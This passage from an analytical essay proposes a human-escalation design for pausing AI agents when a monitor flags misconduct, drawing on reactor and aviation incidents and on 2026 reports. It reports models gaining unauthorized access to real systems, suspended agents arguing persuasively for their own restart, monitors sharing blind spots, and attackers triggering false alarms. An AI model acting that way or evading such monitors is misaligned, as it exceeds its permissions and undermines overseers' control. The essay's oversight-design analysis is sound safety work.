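| Within 30 minutes | The safety engineer and the project lead, who received the alert together, examine the agents' commands | The safety engineer can recommend a restart but not order one |
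| Within 4 hours | An executive with no responsibility for the launch decides whether to restart the agents | The executive, in writing |
| After 4 hours without a decision | The six agents stay suspended | The executive or a named deputy, in writing |
| Before a restart against the engineer's advice | The board's safety committee and an outside evaluator automatically receive the decision and the reasons | Nobody in the company can block the notice |

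The pause comes first because agents can do a lot in the time it takes to wake an engineer. The urgency is closer to that of two converging aircraft than to that of the pump, where the crew had four hours. The pause should also disrupt as little as possible. At Davis-Besse, the supervisor put off a remedy that would have shut the plant for days, and an executive might put off anything that stopped the whole launch.

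Suppose that suspending six agents causes 1 unit of harm and prevents 50 units when the alert is true. The pause is worthwhile if more than 2% of such alerts are true. If suspending all 200 agents caused 30 units of harm and prevented no more than the smaller pause, more than 60% of the alerts would have to be true. One alert can therefore justify suspending six agents without justifying suspending all 200.

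Only a few kinds of alert should trigger the pause, just as aviation gives precedence to resolution advisories but not to every message from the same computer. An alert that an agent has used a password without permission is a good candidate because staff can check it against a record, which they can't do with a general impression that the agent is behaving oddly.

The engineer and the project lead receive the alert at the same time because at Beznau, operators isolated a broken steam line without their supervisor learning of the break. The engineer reports to someone outside the product team, like the French safety engineer who works independently of the shift manager. But the engineer cannot cancel the pause alone, because the leak analysts at Marshall explained away a valid alarm even though they were also independent.

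To restart the agents, the executive has to write down whether the alert seems false, or seems true but the problem it reports is less harmful than the delay, and what evidence would change the decision. The offshore stop-work rule also requires a written decision from whoever lets work resume. The project lead does not decide whether to restart the agents, because at Watts Bar the pressure to continue came from the people responsible for the schedule. A chief executive could still overrule everyone, but only by giving the same written explanation.

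If nobody decides within four hours, the AI agents should stay suspended. A new explanation should not restart them or extend anyone's deadline, because Enbridge's staff used one to stretch a ten-minute limit to 59 minutes.

The software keeps the record where the project team cannot edit it, since the Watts Bar crew left their event out of the operating log. The safety engineer enters an opinion before hearing the executive's, because people who agree aloud with a majority may privately disagree. Someone later determines whether each alert was true, including alerts the executive overruled with no resulting harm. Without those cases, the company cannot learn how often its monitor is wrong.

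The company must also know when the monitor is not working. Some American reactors had safety displays that did not work, although their owners had declared them operational. Anthropic had a similar problem with its classifiers, filters meant to detect requests that could help someone make biological weapons. According to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the filters were off for 11 months and 133 million exchanges with contractors. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company had not noticed the gap earlier. One precaution would be to send the monitor a harmless test case every hour and treat a missing response as an alert.

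### Who outside management learns of it?

In the design above, the board's safety committee and an outside evaluator learn of every disputed restart, because senior managers may be the source of the pressure. US companies are starting to create some of these roles.

According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House on deadlines for safety measures. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

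The dates carry out the September accord reported in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the dated commitments gives the internal team or the auditor the power to stop anything, so a company could meet them all and still let a project lead dismiss the alert about the password.

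An outside review can still be informative. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. METR staff assessed that claim in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

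This is only partly reassuring, because the models' abilities are growing. The reviewers also relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments.

METR has since had more access. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

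Evaluators who have access to a company's evidence may not be able to publish it. In November, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. An evaluator who learns of a disputed restart should have at least that right, so that the company can protect a technical secret but cannot conceal that it overruled a warning.

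In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July, although it agreed that the catastrophic risk was low then. This disagreement resembles the problem at Davis-Besse, where the supervisor was waiting for a limit that the plant had already passed. Anthropic said in a securities filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A threshold that takes months of expert judgment to assess is a poor trigger for a pause compared with an unauthorized login, which staff can confirm in minutes.

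Gyges, a blogger, doubts that embedded evaluators can restrain a company at all. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR also discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These are good reasons not to rely on METR to stop a dangerous project, but the design only requires the evaluator to receive a notice and be free to mention it. A company that could end the arrangement after an embarrassing notice would still have too much control, so the contract should run for a fixed term.

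A government recipient would not necessarily be more independent. As of November, officials at the US government's AI center, part of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Giving a board or trust the power to ask questions is not enough either, because it may not use that power. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the company's management, can request an outside review of the risk report but had not done so, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Automatic notices avoid this problem because nobody has to decide to ask.

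Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. But the Act defines serious incidents largely by the harm they cause, so if a manager overruled a valid alert and no harm followed, there would probably be nothing to report.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An outside channel helps little if employees are afraid to talk to the person at the other end. OpenAI said on October 9, 2026, that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dispute.

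OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no more detail about what the researchers had done.

The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in their own posts. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Korbak said his job was to talk to METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and that the reason he was given for his firing was how he had communicated with it.

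The public evidence does not show which account is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, some of which could help an attacker, and a researcher could break a sensible confidentiality rule while trying to make AI safer. The researchers also feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. They could have had this effect even if the firings were justified, because colleagues who do not know what the three did wrong may tell an evaluator as little as possible.

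The letter is evidence of what three people feared, but it is unclear how many others felt the same because nobody has published interviews with OpenAI's remaining staff like those the NRC conducted at Watts Bar. Such interviews would be worthwhile at any company that relies on outside evaluators. The company could also agree with the evaluator in advance on what staff may share without permission, and have someone outside management settle disputes before anyone is disciplined.

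### Should a warning stop the work by default?

Some people would make every serious warning trigger a pause unless a named person overrules it in writing. Others want a human to decide before anything stops, because the monitor may be wrong, manipulated or misaligned.

Supporters of the automatic pause can cite the Watts Bar operators, who said managers expected proof of danger before any delay, and the copilots at Yogyakarta and Chuuk, who never used their authority to take over. With an automatic pause, a hesitant employee does not have to defy anyone, because the agents have already stopped and the manager must justify restarting them.

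One argument against deferring to automated warnings is that they can be wrong. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) lists several examples of people trusting machines too much, including the UK Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches, despite substantial evidence that the software was at fault. But the paper also compares two American weapons systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. The Army's practices favored the machine, the Navy's favored the human, and both led to harmful mistakes. The comparison suggests that neither the machine nor the human is the safe choice in general.

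Manipulation is a more specific worry. An attacker who knows what triggers the pause could set it off whenever the company's agents were defending its network, or cause so many false alarms that executives began approving restarts without reviewing them. A misaligned monitor could hold up useful safety research. It could also do harm by failing to raise an alarm, and an automatic pause would not protect against that.

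Part of the dispute disappears if the pause is small and short. In the password example, a human still makes the final decision and can restart the agents in minutes. The monitor can stop six agents, but it cannot start or delete anything, or keep the agents suspended once the executive has signed. People can still disagree about what should happen before anyone has decided, and how hard it should be to overrule the monitor.

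The case for discretion is stronger when a pause would affect the whole company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes two criticisms by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate: that Anthropic's revised safety policy dropped its unilateral commitment to slow or stop when it could not show that the risks were acceptable, and that a separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on how the company uses its models internally. Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility. A company that stopped for months while its competitors continued might give up a great deal without making anyone safer. That argument is harder to make against suspending six agents for four hours.

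To choose between the two approaches, a company would need to know what share of each kind of alert is true, how much disruption a pause causes, and how much damage the agents do while people are still deciding. It could collect most of this information itself. If staff reliably stop the agents within a minute of a true alert, an automatic pause adds little. If they take an hour, or if managers often talk them out of it, the case for the automatic pause is much stronger. Security staff could also try to trigger false alarms to find out how easily an attacker could do it.

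The company could measure the effect of pressure from managers by staging alerts. An agent would appear to misuse a password in a harmless copy of the company's systems, and the employees on duty would not know it was a test. The agent would stop automatically in half the tests, and an employee would have to stop it in the other half. In some tests of each kind, a project lead would press for the work to continue. Researchers could then compare how long the agent kept running, or how soon it restarted after an automatic stop, with and without that pressure. This would come closer to testing the conflict in the pump example than any experiment on automation bias, although employees would eventually suspect that alerts were tests.

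### Where the comparison with control rooms weakens

A resolution advisory is one of a few short commands, and pilots can practice all of them. An AI model can give advice on almost anything and argue for it, and its arguments can change people's opinions, as in the experiment on moral judgments. Persuasive advice is useful if it is right, but a manager who wants to continue could ask the suspended agents for an explanation and get a convincing one.

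There is some reason to worry about those explanations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems partly to "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The alert should therefore list the commands, the time and the rule that the agents broke, with no argument for a conclusion. The engineer should examine that record before anything the agents wrote in their own defense.

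Monitors and the models they watch may also make the same mistakes. In the earlier example, two people each miss 20% of leaks. If their errors are unrelated, only 4% of leaks get past both of them. If half of each person's misses come from a shared blind spot, about 11% do. Two copies of the same model could share nearly all their blind spots, in which case the second would catch almost nothing that the first missed.

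Anthropic's search for incidents illustrates the problem. Anthropic first ran an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts, which record what its models did, and found three cases of unauthorized access. The search missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident. Staff discovered that set in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this larger search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

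The result is encouraging, but Claude was reviewing the behavior of Claude models and might overlook whatever they tend to overlook. The fourth incident came to light because staff had to prepare records for outsiders, which supports using checks that do not depend on the same model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise includes a review by Claude of the report's misalignment assessment. This review may catch errors that people missed, but it is not independent of the system being assessed.

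The 9.2 million flags marked possible internet access, not misconduct, so they do not provide a false-alarm rate. But the scan shows how rare serious incidents can be. Suppose that each of the four incidents involved one transcript, and that a monitor caught all four while wrongly flagging only one innocent transcript in a million. It would produce about 481 false alarms, and only 0.8% of its alerts would be true, which is below the 2% needed to justify even the small pause in the password example. A monitor restricted to agents with access to sensitive systems might do much better, though outsiders cannot tell without published rates. Misconduct should be more common among the transcripts it examines and do more harm.

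The idea of a safe state may be the hardest one to transfer. A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, but engineers know what condition they need to reach and crews practice reaching it. Suspending six agents is safe only if they have not already started other programs elsewhere, and it could do harm if they were halfway through a security repair. Withdrawing a model that customers already use might interrupt work at a hospital or a power company. People also disagree about whether the world would be safer if one AI company stopped while others continued.

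Anthropic's risk report separates reversible threats from irreversible ones, and describes both monitoring that reviews activity afterward and controls that block actions. A review an hour later may be soon enough to restore a changed file, but not to recover a secret that an agent has sent to someone else. Before giving an agent access to a system, the company should decide which actions to block rather than review afterward, what condition to leave the system in if the agent stops halfway, and who can finish the job by hand. Staff should then practice this plan during normal operations.
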